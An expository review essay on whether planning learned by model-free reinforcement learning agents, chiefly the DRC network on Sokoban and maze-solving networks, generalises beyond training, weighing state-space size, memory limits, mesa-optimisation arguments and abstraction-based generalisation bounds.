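# Whether learned planning generalises beyond its training environment, and how environment size and state-space complexity affect it

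## Planning, state spaces and kinds of generalisation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action that leads to a new situation, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Neural networks trained this way on small grid puzzles sometimes learn to plan, even though nobody gave them a planning procedure. It is much less clear how widely this planning generalises. It might work only on puzzles like those in training, or it might also work on bigger puzzles, puzzles built differently, or even other tasks. This may depend heavily on the size and variety of the training environment.

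In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off again and 0.01 for every step. This scheme doesn't directly reward looking ahead, so if the agent ends up planning, it is because planning helped it earn reward.

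Their method was model-free, meaning that the agent learns from reward alone, without being given a model of the environment or a planning procedure. MuZero, a well-known model-based agent, instead runs a ready-made search algorithm over a learned model of its game. The term "model-free" describes what the designers supply and leaves open what the network contains after training.

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes and holds while it runs, and they change with every observation. The Sokoban network studied most closely, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), has 1.29 million weights. On a 10×10 board, each of its three layers holds 6,400 activations, or 64 per square. Anything the network has learned about Sokoban in general has to be in the weights. Since these are the same for every level, a plan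 for a particular level has to be in the activations.

### Plans, search and heuristics

The definitions used from here on come from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A plan, for them, is simply a sequence of future actions. That is a thin notion, and on its own it says nothing about whether a network has a plan or makes any use of it. So they add a second definition, the causally represented plan. Write $z_t$ for the network's activations now, $s_k$ for a possible later state of the puzzle, $a_k$ for the action the agent will take there, and $m$ for some simple model that reads activations. The plan is causally represented if two conditions hold:

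- Prediction: $m$ can extract the plan from the activations accurately enough, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average over future steps.
- Causality: editing $z_t$ changes the agent's later actions, and changes them in the way $m$ predicts.

In practice $m$ is usually a linear probe, a small classifier that works on weighted sums of activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes with only 160 parameters. Each probe took the activations at one square and predicted, for instance, the direction in which a box would next leave that square, or that no box ever would. The small size matters because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle itself from whatever copy of the board the activations contain, so its accuracy would not show that the network had a plan. As a further check, they trained the same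 kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse.

The causality condition is needed because a probe may pick up information in the activations that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. To rule this out, an experimenter overwrites the activations so that the probe's output changes from "up" to "left", then observes where the box goes.

Search is a stronger notion than either kind of plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The candidates may be partial and the evaluation rough, but search requires at least two possible futures and some comparison between them. General search is search that still works when the goal, the layout or the rules change. A search procedure can easily fail to be general, for example if its way of scoring plans only makes sense for boxes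 and targets. The distinction matters for AI safety, where researchers worry about mesa-optimisers, trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective.

A heuristic picks an action based on features of the current situation, without comparing possible futures. Two examples are "step towards the exit unless a wall is in the way" and "push the nearest box towards the nearest target". (Computer scientists also use the word for the quick estimates that search algorithms use to score positions, but here it has only the first meaning.) Heuristics can be numerous and intricate, and together they can even produce a plan. For example, a rule could mark each square with an arrow depending on the arrows next to it. Repeating the rule enough times would produce a whole route without comparing routes.

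Papers use "planning" to mean different things, so the claim that a network plans is stronger in some than in others. Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Because their definition requires evaluation, it is close to what Taufeeque and colleagues call search.

Guez and colleagues argued for judging whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning process almost perfectly, merely because of its inner workings. Their test looked for three signs: success in new situations, learning from fairly little data, and better play with more time to think. They measured the last with what are now called thinking steps, which are extra passes through the network on an unchanged observation before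 it acts. Up to ten such steps raised success on medium-difficulty Sokoban levels by about 5%.

This evidence is suggestive, but a good set of heuristics could produce the same results. Extra passes would help a search that had run out of time, and they would also help the arrow-marking rule above, whose effects need several passes to spread across the board. In a maze with a single route to the exit, an agent that compares routes and one that follows local cues may make the same moves. Bush and colleagues raise this concern about the earlier work on the DRC, which is why they looked inside the network. Behaviour can sometimes show whether a network is searching or using heuristics, if researchers find levels where search and the most plausible heuristics lead to different moves. Such levels are hard to design when nobody knows the network's heuristics.

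The claim that learned planning generalises also risks being circular, because it is true more or less by definition if success on unfamiliar puzzles is part of the test for planning. As far as possible, researchers need separate tests for whether a network plans and where its planning works.

### Two puzzles

A grid maze consists of open squares and wall squares, with a starting square and an exit. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Guez and colleagues used a loose version, a 32×32 grid scattered with blocks, while *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a 10×10 maze with narrow corridors and dead ends. As long as bumping into obstacles does not end the game, a wrong turn only wastes time, because the agent can always walk back.

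Sokoban adds boxes and targets, usually one target per box, and the agent wins when every target has a box on it. The agent pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond is free, and cannot push two boxes at once. Because it also cannot pull, a box in a corner can never be moved. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, perhaps long before the agent runs out of moves. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can reverse any mistake. An agent with poor foresight will therefore do much worse in Sokoban than in a maze, which is a large part of why planning researchers like it.

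Most of the work discussed later uses Boxoban, a collection of 10×10 levels with four boxes each. A wall around the edge of each level leaves an 8×8 playable area. The main training set contains 900,000 levels.

Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban level is solvable is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) explains that the shortest solution can be exponentially long, so there may be no short proof that a level is solvable. Culberson's result concerns boards that can grow without limit, however. Any single 8×8 level is finite, so a computer could in principle tabulate the right move for every position in it.

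### What "environment size" can mean

The state space of an environment is the set of all situations it can be in. In a maze with one mover, a state is just the square the agent stands on, so a maze with 64 open squares has 64 states. In Sokoban a state also includes the position of every box. With $n$ open squares and $k$ identical boxes, the agent can stand on any of $n$ squares and the boxes can occupy any $k$ of the others, which gives at most

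$$n \times \binom{n-1}{k}$$

states. For one level with 89 open squares and four boxes, *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) arrives at 207,538,210. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Open squares | Boxes | States, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (8×8, no inner walls) | 0 (a maze) | 64 |
| 64 | 4 | 38,122,560 |
| 64 | 7 | about 35 billion |
| 89 | 4 | 207,538,210 |
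| 256 (16×16, no inner walls) | 0 (a maze) | 256 |
| 256 | 4 | about 44 billion |

Doubling the side length of an empty maze multiplies its number of states by four, while doubling the side length of a four-box Sokoban board multiplies it by more than a thousand. Going from four boxes to seven on a board of the same size has nearly as large an effect. The conference slides *Sokoban* (1999) put the game's search space at about $10^{98}$, compared with $10^{13}$ for the 15-puzzle. No 8×8 level could come near $10^{98}$ states.

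So "a bigger environment" may mean more squares or more states, and the two don't always increase together. The number of states also depends somewhat on which boards are counted as the same. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* treats two boards as the same if the boxes match and the player can walk from one position to the other without pushing anything. On an open 8×8 board with four boxes, this cuts the count by a factor of up to 60. A network might find a similar or larger reduction, so the raw count is only an upper limit on how many states a planner would need to track.

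The number of different training levels is a third kind of size, independent of the other two. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 Sokoban levels, all with the same board size and number of boxes. The larger training sets had a greater variety of layouts, but the state space of each level was no larger.

Some formal treatments blur this distinction. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of levels as one large environment whose state includes the level itself. By that count, a network trained on a million small mazes has faced an enormous state space, although no single maze had more than 64 states. Both ways of counting are valid, but they suggest different predictions about what training will produce. Below, "state space" means the states of a single level unless otherwise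 stated.

### Four grades of generalisation

Kirk and colleagues stress that "generalisation" names a class of problems, and that a method that helps with some of them may do harm in others. Four grades of generalisation are enough for the evidence here: new levels of the same kind, larger or harder levels, structural change, and a different task. In all four the test is zero-shot, meaning the network gets no further training on the test levels. If it did, the experiment would measure how quickly it learns.

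In the mildest test, a network trains on some Boxoban levels and is tested on others from the same generator. A large drop in success between training and test levels is a sign of memorisation. A small drop is less informative, because an agent that moves at random does equally badly on both. Heuristics can also do very well on the test levels, because these have the same size and the same sorts of corners and corridors as the training levels.

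Larger or harder levels require extrapolation, which means success on problems beyond anything seen in training. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says an experiment measures interpolation if the test settings fall within the limits of the training settings, and extrapolation if they fall outside. Training on 10×10 mazes and testing on 30×30 ones would therefore measure extrapolation. Guez and colleagues also measured it when they tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven.

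Size and difficulty are not quite the same. Taufeeque and colleagues built large zig-zag levels that are straightforward except for their length. Difficulty can also be relative to the networks, as in Boxoban, whose medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier trained networks had failed to solve. A network may also fail on a larger board simply because of its architecture. The last layers of the DRC accept boards of only one size, so it cannot run on a bigger one without modification.

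Structural change alters the kind of problem, though the size may stay the same. The standard example is adding loops to a maze. A maze without loops has exactly one route between any two squares, and an agent can find it by ruling out dead ends. In a maze with loops, this method may leave several routes and no way to choose the shortest. An agent that already compared path lengths would still be able to choose it. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues studied levels in which walls appear and disappear during play, which never happens in training.

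A different task changes the goal, or changes the rules so much that the old kind of solution no longer counts. For example, a maze network might have to visit every square, a Sokoban network might have to keep boxes away from the targets, or either might have to play chess. General search would be most evident at this grade of generalisation. The boundary with structural change is fuzzy. A Sokoban variant in which the agent can pull boxes could go on either side, and in doubtful cases it is better to say what changed than to argue over the label.

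The grades have no strict order. A network might handle loops at the maze size it trained on but fail in larger mazes, or handle larger mazes but fail on loops. Later evidence is therefore sorted by grade, and success at one grade is treated as only weak evidence about the others.

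## The argument from state spaces too large to hold in activations

A Sokoban level has far more states than a maze of the same size. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, suggested on the AI safety podcast AXRP in January 2025 that this difference affects what kind of planning a network learns. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked him about Alex Turner's work on a network that navigates mazes to reach cheese. Filan understood Turner to see that network more as a set of competing impulses than as a single planner. Garriga-Alonso saw his own Sokoban network as a planner and thought the difference between the two environments mattered a great deal.

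His team had started with mazes too. They trained a recurrent network, and it learned dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends until only the route to the exit is left. He was willing to call this planning, but thought it worked only for that one kind of problem. In numbered form, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The maze network has an activation for every location in the maze.
2. Only the agent moves, so the locations are the only states.
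3. The network can therefore represent every state and consider all of them at once.
4. A method that does this can be specific to mazes, as dead-end filling is, and still solve them.
5. If the state space is too large to fit in the activations, such a method is unavailable, so training should select for more general planning.

The first three steps are close to his own words. He was more tentative about the last one, introducing the larger environment with "perhaps" and then breaking off to explain the maze case. But he then said that mazes select less strongly for long-term planning, and that any planning they produce "would be less generalizable". These are separate claims, because a large state space could easily make planning more common without making it more general.

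Garriga-Alonso used "planning" to mean something close to search. On AXRP he described a mechanism that considers several possible futures, scores each by some internal criterion and picks the best, though he wasn't sure he entirely believed this picture. In an earlier talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, he said it had been "very easy" to find how his first toy models planned, but he had come to think those models were unrealistic. He was moving to Sokoban, where he hoped to find candidate plans inside the network, each with its own evaluation.

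He also had a reason unrelated to memory, which is that mistakes in a maze do little harm. An agent that always heads up and to the right will often get near the cheese, and it can correct small errors. In the Sokoban version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level. With the same rewards, a ten-step detour in a maze would lose one point, whereas one bad push in Sokoban can lose the 10 points for good. Training therefore rewards foresight more in Sokoban, regardless of the number of states.

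### What a search has to remember

Textbook search algorithms show why it might matter whether the states fit in activations. They start from the current state, work out where each action leads, and continue from the resulting states until they reach a goal. They differ mainly in which state they explore next, which determines how much they must store. *Uninformed Search*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides by Liang, compares the standard methods.

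Breadth-first search explores every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, so it finds a solution with the fewest steps. But it has to store every state it generates, with a pointer to the previous state, so that it can retrace the route at the end. With $b$ actions and a goal $d$ steps away, the storage grows as $b^d$.

Depth-first search follows one line of play as far as it goes, then backs up and changes the most recent choice. It stores only the current path and the untried alternatives along it, or about $b \times m$ states for $b$ actions per state and a maximum depth of $m$. With four actions and a depth of 20, breadth-first search has to store $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, action sequences, while depth-first search stores about $4 \times 20 = 80$ nodes.

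Plain depth-first search can waste a long time on a bad branch, and the solution it finds may be much longer than necessary. Iterative deepening avoids both problems by running depth-first search with a limit of one step, then two, then three. It repeats the early steps many times, but most of the nodes are at the deepest level, so the repetition adds little work. In the example above, it generates only about a third more nodes than breadth-first search. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* also describes how the algorithm saves memory by recomputing what it has thrown away.

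The figure of 1.1 trillion also overstates the storage breadth-first search needs, because many sequences lead to the same state. Stepping left and then right, for instance, returns the agent to where it began. If the search detects repeated states, it can store each state once, so it never needs more entries than there are states. That is at most 64 entries for a maze with 64 open squares, and about 38 million for the open four-box Sokoban level, at any search depth. A depth-first search can avoid storing every visited state by checking for repeats only along its current path, but it may then explore the same state repeatedly by different routes and take exponentially long.

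A large state space rules out methods that keep every state in memory, but a planner with little memory could still search systematically if it had plenty of time. A network such as the DRC has little time either. It performs nine layers of sequential computation before each move, and an episode lasts at most 120 moves. Each layer can process all the squares in parallel, but the network can't visit millions of states one after another, so it has to rely on partial plans and rough estimates. These might amount to a more general kind of planning or to a large stock of Sokoban heuristics, and we can't tell which from the shortage of memory.

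There is a gap on the maze side of the argument as well. Having room for every state allows a network to use a narrow method, but does not force it to. Breadth-first search also keeps every maze square in memory, and it copes with loops and with any choice of start and exit. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a network with another such method built in. It gives each square a value and repeatedly updates all the values at once, using the rewards and the values of neighbouring squares. At square $(i,j)$, the update is

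$$V_{i,j} = \max_a Q(a,i,j)$$

where $Q(a,i,j)$ is the estimated worth of taking action $a$ there. After enough repetitions, information about the exit has spread across the whole maze and the agent can simply walk towards higher values. This works for mazes with loops too. For step 4 to explain why a network ended up with dead-end filling instead, we have to add that training tends to find the narrower method first. That's plausible, since dead-end filling only needs to check whether a square has walls on three sides, but it is an extra assumption.

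Guez and colleagues found that a value iteration network solved 97% of 32×32 gridworlds but only 56% of Sokoban levels, while the DRC solved 99% of each. This is roughly what one would expect if a method that keeps one value per square struggles when a square no longer represents a whole state. However, the value iteration network also had far fewer weights than its competitors, and an ordinary convolutional network with no planning machinery solved 92% of the Sokoban levels. The comparison therefore shows that one way of representing every state works poorly in Sokoban, but not that the more successful networks had learned general search.

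### Counting states against activations

We can check whether Sokoban has too many states to hold in activations by comparing that number with the size of the network's memory. Each of the DRC's three layers carries 6,400 numbers from one pass to the next (two sets of 32 channels, with one number per square in each channel), for a total of 19,200. A 9×9 maze has at most 81 positions, so a network with this much memory could use more than 200 numbers for each position.

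An open 8×8 Sokoban board with four boxes has up to 38,122,560 states. Real levels have inner walls, and one with 35 floor squares has at most 1,623,160.

| Puzzle | States, at most | States per number in the DRC's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 maze | 81 | 0.004 |
| Open 8×8 Sokoban, 1 box | 4,032 | 0.2 |
| Open 8×8 Sokoban, 2 boxes | 124,992 | 6.5 |
| Sokoban with 35 floor squares, 4 boxes | 1,623,160 | 85 |
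| Open 8×8 Sokoban, 4 boxes | 38,122,560 | 1,986 |

By this measure, an open board has too many states to fit in the DRC's memory once it has a second box. The four-box levels used in training far exceed that limit.

The real margin is smaller, though, because the count includes many arrangements that can never occur in a given level. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box that starts against the outer wall, for example, can never leave it. A planner can also treat positions as the same if the agent can walk from one to the other without pushing a box. If the agent can always reach every free square, only the box arrangements matter, and the level with 35 floor squares has 52,360 of those, less than three times the size of the DRC's memory. A cramped level might well fit once the unreachable arrangements are removed.

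The choice of activations to count matters less. Besides the numbers it carries forward, each layer computes four more sets of the same size during a pass. Counting everything in all three layers over the three passes before a move gives 172,800 numbers, which is nine times as many but still far fewer than 1.6 million.

A more serious problem is that one activation need not stand for one state. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the DRC stores its plans in path channels, sets of activations that mark, for each square, the direction in which a box or the agent will move from there. An idealised version with one channel per direction would need only $4 \times 64 = 256$ numbers to cover box moves on an 8×8 board. Adding a fifth box would multiply the number of states by twelve without requiring any more channels. (The real network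 uses many more than four, partly to keep track of boxes that cross the same square at different times.)

The count therefore shows only that the DRC can't keep a separate entry for every state. It could still break the states into parts and handle the parts in a way specific to Sokoban, without anything resembling general search. Step 5 doesn't account for this possibility and is probably the weakest point in the argument.

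### Arguments from variety

Guez and colleagues had earlier also argued that some environments favour learned planning, but on different grounds. They chose puzzles with far too many possible layouts for a network to memorise the right action for each observation, and reasoned that it would do better to work out an answer for the level in front of it. This argument depends on the limited number of weights, because 1.29 million of them have to serve for 900,000 training levels and any new ones. It doesn't depend on activations, and would apply equally to a million small mazes. They also did not conclude that the result would be general, and described what their networks had learned as an algorithm for approximate planning "tailored to the domain".

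In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. Training can do most of the optimisation itself, by tuning a set of heuristics until they suit the task, or it can produce a network that does part of the optimisation while it runs, by searching for good actions. The researchers measured this optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

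Their toy model shows when search is worth having. Suppose an environment contains $N$ instances, such as different levels, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend in total. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can do $x$ bits of search on any instance it meets, and divides the rest among the instances as tuning. Each instance then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

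bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this largest. Suppose one more bit of search costs 50 bits of training. With 10 levels, those 50 bits could have bought 5 bits of tuning for each level, so tuning is the better use. With 900,000 levels they would have bought almost nothing for each, and search is better. In general, more search pays for itself as long as the next bit costs less than $N$ bits.

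Hubinger and colleagues say that the model's assumptions are questionable. They admit, for example, that it's unclear how to divide an environment into instances. The least realistic assumption for Sokoban may be that each level needs a completely different policy. Every level has corners to avoid, so tuning for one level helps with the others, and heuristics remain competitive for longer than the formula suggests. $N$ counts instances, not the states within them, so in this model a million small mazes favour search far more than a single huge Sokoban level does. Treating each state as an instance would make $N$ depend on level size, but neighbouring states in a level share most of their solution, so they fit the assumption of completely different policies even worse.

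The same authors also argue that training could produce search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short way of encoding a complicated policy. In Go and chess, one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well across a vast number of board positions. This is closer to an argument from size, although the number of positions matters only because they have so much structure in common. Their other example is a single long maze, where a list of every turn would be longer than a program that finds paths through any maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver from that one maze.

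Here they differ from Garriga-Alonso. The maze has one state per square, so every state fits in the activations, but they still think general search could emerge. In their example, search is worthwhile because the network has to save weights.

Hubinger and colleagues list several other conditions that affect whether a network learns to search. Recurrence and memory should make search easier to learn, because the network can save intermediate results. Time pressure should make it less likely, because it favours answers worked out during training. Gradual training methods may fail to find a search procedure if half-built versions of it perform badly. The DRC is recurrent and carries its activations from one move to the next, but it does little computation before each move, so it meets only some of these conditions.

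Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in more advanced systems than those of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim that the small DRC already is one, citing its internal planning and a set of activations that work somewhat like learned values for moves. Their 2024 paper had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. How far these findings conflict depends on how much a system must compare plans to count as an optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues had warned that "optimiser" has no precise general definition. A mesa-optimiser can also be narrow, so a network that searches only for ways to push boxes onto targets would still qualify.

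John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) argues for the stronger conclusion. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes any problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. The key property is that the process is retargetable, meaning that a different goal produces a different plan. A route-finding program is retargetable because it accepts any start and destination on its map.

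Wentworth's argument also begins with compactness. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it, and training is more likely to find one. If the training problems vary a lot, the network needs to be general, and the compact way to achieve this is to reuse a few general parts. He adds that search is naturally recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A network that solves subproblems in this way would benefit from being able to change goals internally, even if its overall goal never changed.

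Wentworth's main argument explicitly assumes that the environment "varies enough". Boxoban's layouts vary a lot but its goal is always the same, so it only partly meets this assumption. The point about recursion better explains how size could matter. In a maze, the subproblems are just shorter mazes. In Sokoban, moving a box may first require walking round to its far side or clearing another box out of the way, and adding boxes creates more of these subproblems. Because a single level poses many different problems, a network might benefit from a retargetable planner. This would be a reason to expect more general planning in more complex puzzles, whether or not their states are too large to hold in the activations.

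Even a retargetable planner might generalise better to new goals than to new environments. Wentworth argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. He gives the example of straight-line distance, which is useful for almost any road trip but misleading in some other environments. A network that relied on such heuristics might do well when given a new destination but badly if the rules of movement changed.

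### What the argument predicts

If Garriga-Alonso is right, planning learned on puzzles with more states than a network can hold in its activations should transfer better to changes of structure or goal than planning learned on small puzzles. Success on new levels of the same kind wouldn't be enough to show this.

Larger mazes would be a weak test of this argument, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square and so has more activations on a larger board. The DRC's core has 192 activations per square whatever the board size, and a maze has at most one state per square. Adding movable objects makes the number of states grow much faster than the number of squares. A cleaner experiment would keep the board size and the number of training levels fixed, vary the number of boxes, and then test the trained networks on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

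Shrinking the network while keeping the same puzzle would also test the memory argument. An open one-box level has 4,032 states, which fit in the DRC's 19,200 activations. With 6 channels per layer instead of 32, the network would have only 3,600 activations, too few to hold them all. Taken literally, the memory argument implies that this smaller network should plan more generally, provided it can still learn the task, which few people would expect. Guez and colleagues found that a smaller DRC generalised worse than the larger one, but it also had fewer weights and less computation, and neither version could hold every state of a four-box level.

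Any experiment also has to separate size from the cost of mistakes. Four-box Sokoban differs from a maze in both respects, so a comparison between those two can't show which of them matters. Other puzzles can fill in the gaps:

| | States fit in a DRC-sized memory | States do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Every move can be undone | Maze | 15-puzzle |
| Some moves are permanent | One-box Sokoban | Four-box Sokoban |

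The 15-puzzle should produce more general planning than one-box Sokoban if memory matters more, but less general planning if the severity of mistakes matters more.

A network whose planning stayed specific to its puzzle, even though the states far outnumbered its activations, would count against the memory argument. So would a network that learned to plan generally in an environment small enough to hold in its activations. The most informative result against the argument would be that generality rose with the number and variety of training levels but hardly changed with the number of states in each level. The arguments from variety would then explain the results, and the memory argument would add little. All these arguments are about what training tends to select for, so a single exceptional network would weaken them without refuting them.

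## Two rival views: more heuristics, or better abstractions

Garriga-Alonso expects larger state spaces to produce more general planning. One rival view is that a large state space makes search require too much computation, so training produces heuristics instead of planning. Another is that the number of states hardly matters, and that what a network learns carries over to new puzzles if its representations leave out irrelevant differences.

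### The cost of running a search

Hubinger et al. and Wentworth argued that training favours search partly because a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) replies that a compact program can take a very long time to run. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of compactness, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of running time. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. The program is a few lines long, but it needs about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average to sort 20 different items.

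Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, works under a different constraint, because the designers fix in advance how much computation the network can use. The essay's hypothetical example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within those limits, and using less computation brings no benefit. A search inside the network takes up computation that could have run better heuristics, so it has to improve the agent's moves by more than those heuristics would.

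The essay says little about state-space size, but its reasoning applies there too. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of moves considered, while the computation available to the network stays fixed. In a bigger puzzle the network can therefore examine a smaller share of the futures, whereas a heuristic such as "don't push a box into a corner" takes about as much computation as before. If this is right, training in larger state spaces favours heuristics more.

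The essay makes an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. It argues that an agent has no shortcuts to learn there, so search is efficient compared with the alternatives and the network may well end up using it. Garriga-Alonso thinks nearly the opposite, that mazes suit narrow methods. His own network learned dead-end filling, which suggests that even random mazes contain shortcuts, at least when they have no loops.

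Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "search". The essay uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. A reader objected in the comments that good search methods rarely work by listing options and instead save effort, for example by reusing the results of earlier subproblems. The author replied that people solving problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which is "not very search-like". But that counts as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which requires only two candidates and a comparison. A network that compared a handful of partial routes would therefore refute the essay under their definition but be consistent with it under the essay's own.

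In a milder form of this view, networks would learn stacks of heuristics mixed with pieces of search procedures. A chess grandmaster with one second to move doesn't work through a tree of variations, but years of doing so have shaped which moves look good to them. Such a network might use separate mechanisms for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm can play both. We therefore couldn't infer much about how general the network was from finding fragments of search inside it.

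### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser works out an answer when a problem comes up. For example, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position and picks the move that does best. An amortised optimiser does most of its computation beforehand, by training a function that maps problems straight to answers. Using the function then takes little computation, and the computation spent on training is spread over many problems.

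Model-free reinforcement learning trains amortised optimisers. Rewards shape the network's weights during training, and afterwards the network generalises from what worked. In these terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that forms inside an amortised one because solving each problem afresh was the best way to produce good answers.

Direct and amortised optimisers should generalise differently. A chess program based on tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. Millidge argues that current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately arbitrarily far from their training data, so neither can an amortised agent built from one. A direct optimiser can keep working in unfamiliar situations if its model of the rules still holds and it has enough time.

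He also reports that direct methods have been extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games, but work much less well when there are very many states and actions. Successful systems usually combine the two approaches. A learned policy identifies promising moves, and a learned value estimate replaces search of the deeper parts of the tree. As the tree grows, more of the result depends on what was learned in training. This supports the heuristics view, although the evidence concerns search that designers built in and doesn't show what training would produce on its own.

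Millidge thought the networks of the time were poorly suited to forming direct optimisers internally, because they made one pass of fixed length, with no recurrence and no support for branching, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this. The objection applies less to the DRC, which is recurrent and makes several passes before each move.

### What a fixed amount of computation rules out

Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete puts a firmer limit on search. If a single network could correctly judge whether Sokoban levels of any size were solvable, using computation that grew only polynomially with the board, every problem in PSPACE could be solved in polynomial time, which nearly all computer scientists doubt. We therefore can't expect a network with fixed computation per move to search every level exhaustively.

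The theorem doesn't apply to a single board size, but the DRC's nine layers of computation per move are still far too few for an exhaustive search. The level with 35 floor squares has up to 1.6 million states, so the DRC would have to visit up to about 180,000 per layer to cover them all.

Partial search is still possible. Culberson's result concerns the hardest levels, and most training levels may be much easier. A recurrent network can also continue a computation from one pass to the next, as the gains from thinking steps suggest, and learned shortcuts can rule out most options before the network compares any. For example, a network that never considers pushing a box into a corner also skips every position that would follow. It might then have enough computation left to compare two or three plans for the box that matters most.

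However, a search that depends on such shortcuts may generalise no further than the shortcuts do. A box in a corner is stuck only because the agent can't pull. If a new version of the game allowed pulling, the network might ignore the best plans while comparing the remaining ones correctly. The reply therefore makes it plausible that networks search in large state spaces, but it doesn't show that their search would still work if the rules changed.

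### A small abstraction for an infinite space

The other view starts from the observation that very different states can call for the same action. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid, looking for a goal square. It never observes its position, only "warm" after a move that brings it closer to the goal or "cold" after a move that takes it further away.

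Suppose the goal is 40 squares up and 30 to the right. The agent might proceed as follows:

1. It steps up and observes "warm", so the goal is somewhere above.
2. It steps right and observes "warm" again, so the goal is above and to the right.
3. It keeps going up until it observes "cold", which means it has gone one row too far.
4. It steps back down and then walks right until it reaches the goal.

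This takes 72 moves, when the shortest route takes 70. If the goal were 4,000 squares up, the agent would still waste only two moves.

The agent only needs to work out from its history which of eight directions to move in, such as "up and to the right" or "straight left". The grid has infinitely many positions, so no network could hold an activation for each, but the agent doesn't need to search. It can succeed at any distance without planning, so extrapolation to larger problems is weak evidence of planning.

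Mustakim and Lehnert prove a general bound on how much such an agent can lose when it starts from unfamiliar positions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ earns from the test starting positions. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy for them, and $\pi^\phi$ the policy that is best in the abstract version of the training task. Then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{d} \left( A_d + E_d \right)$$

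The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. $A_d$ is the approximation error, which arises when the abstraction merges situations with different rewards or consequences. $E_d$ is the estimation error, which measures how much the abstract training task differs from the abstract test task. The sum has two terms, one weighted by how often $\pi^\star$ visits each situation and the other by how often $\pi^\phi$ does, so errors in rarely visited situations matter little.

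A small abstraction helps because the agent can become familiar with all of it during training. With $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, the share of test time that the agent should expect to spend in abstract states it has never met is

$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}$$

After 1,000 steps, this is 0.7% for eight abstract states and 50% for a thousand. But an abstraction with too few states merges situations that need different actions. The researchers therefore expect the loss to be smallest at some intermediate number of abstract states. The paper doesn't fully prove this, because its upper bound on one part of the approximation error slowly rises again towards a constant as states are added.

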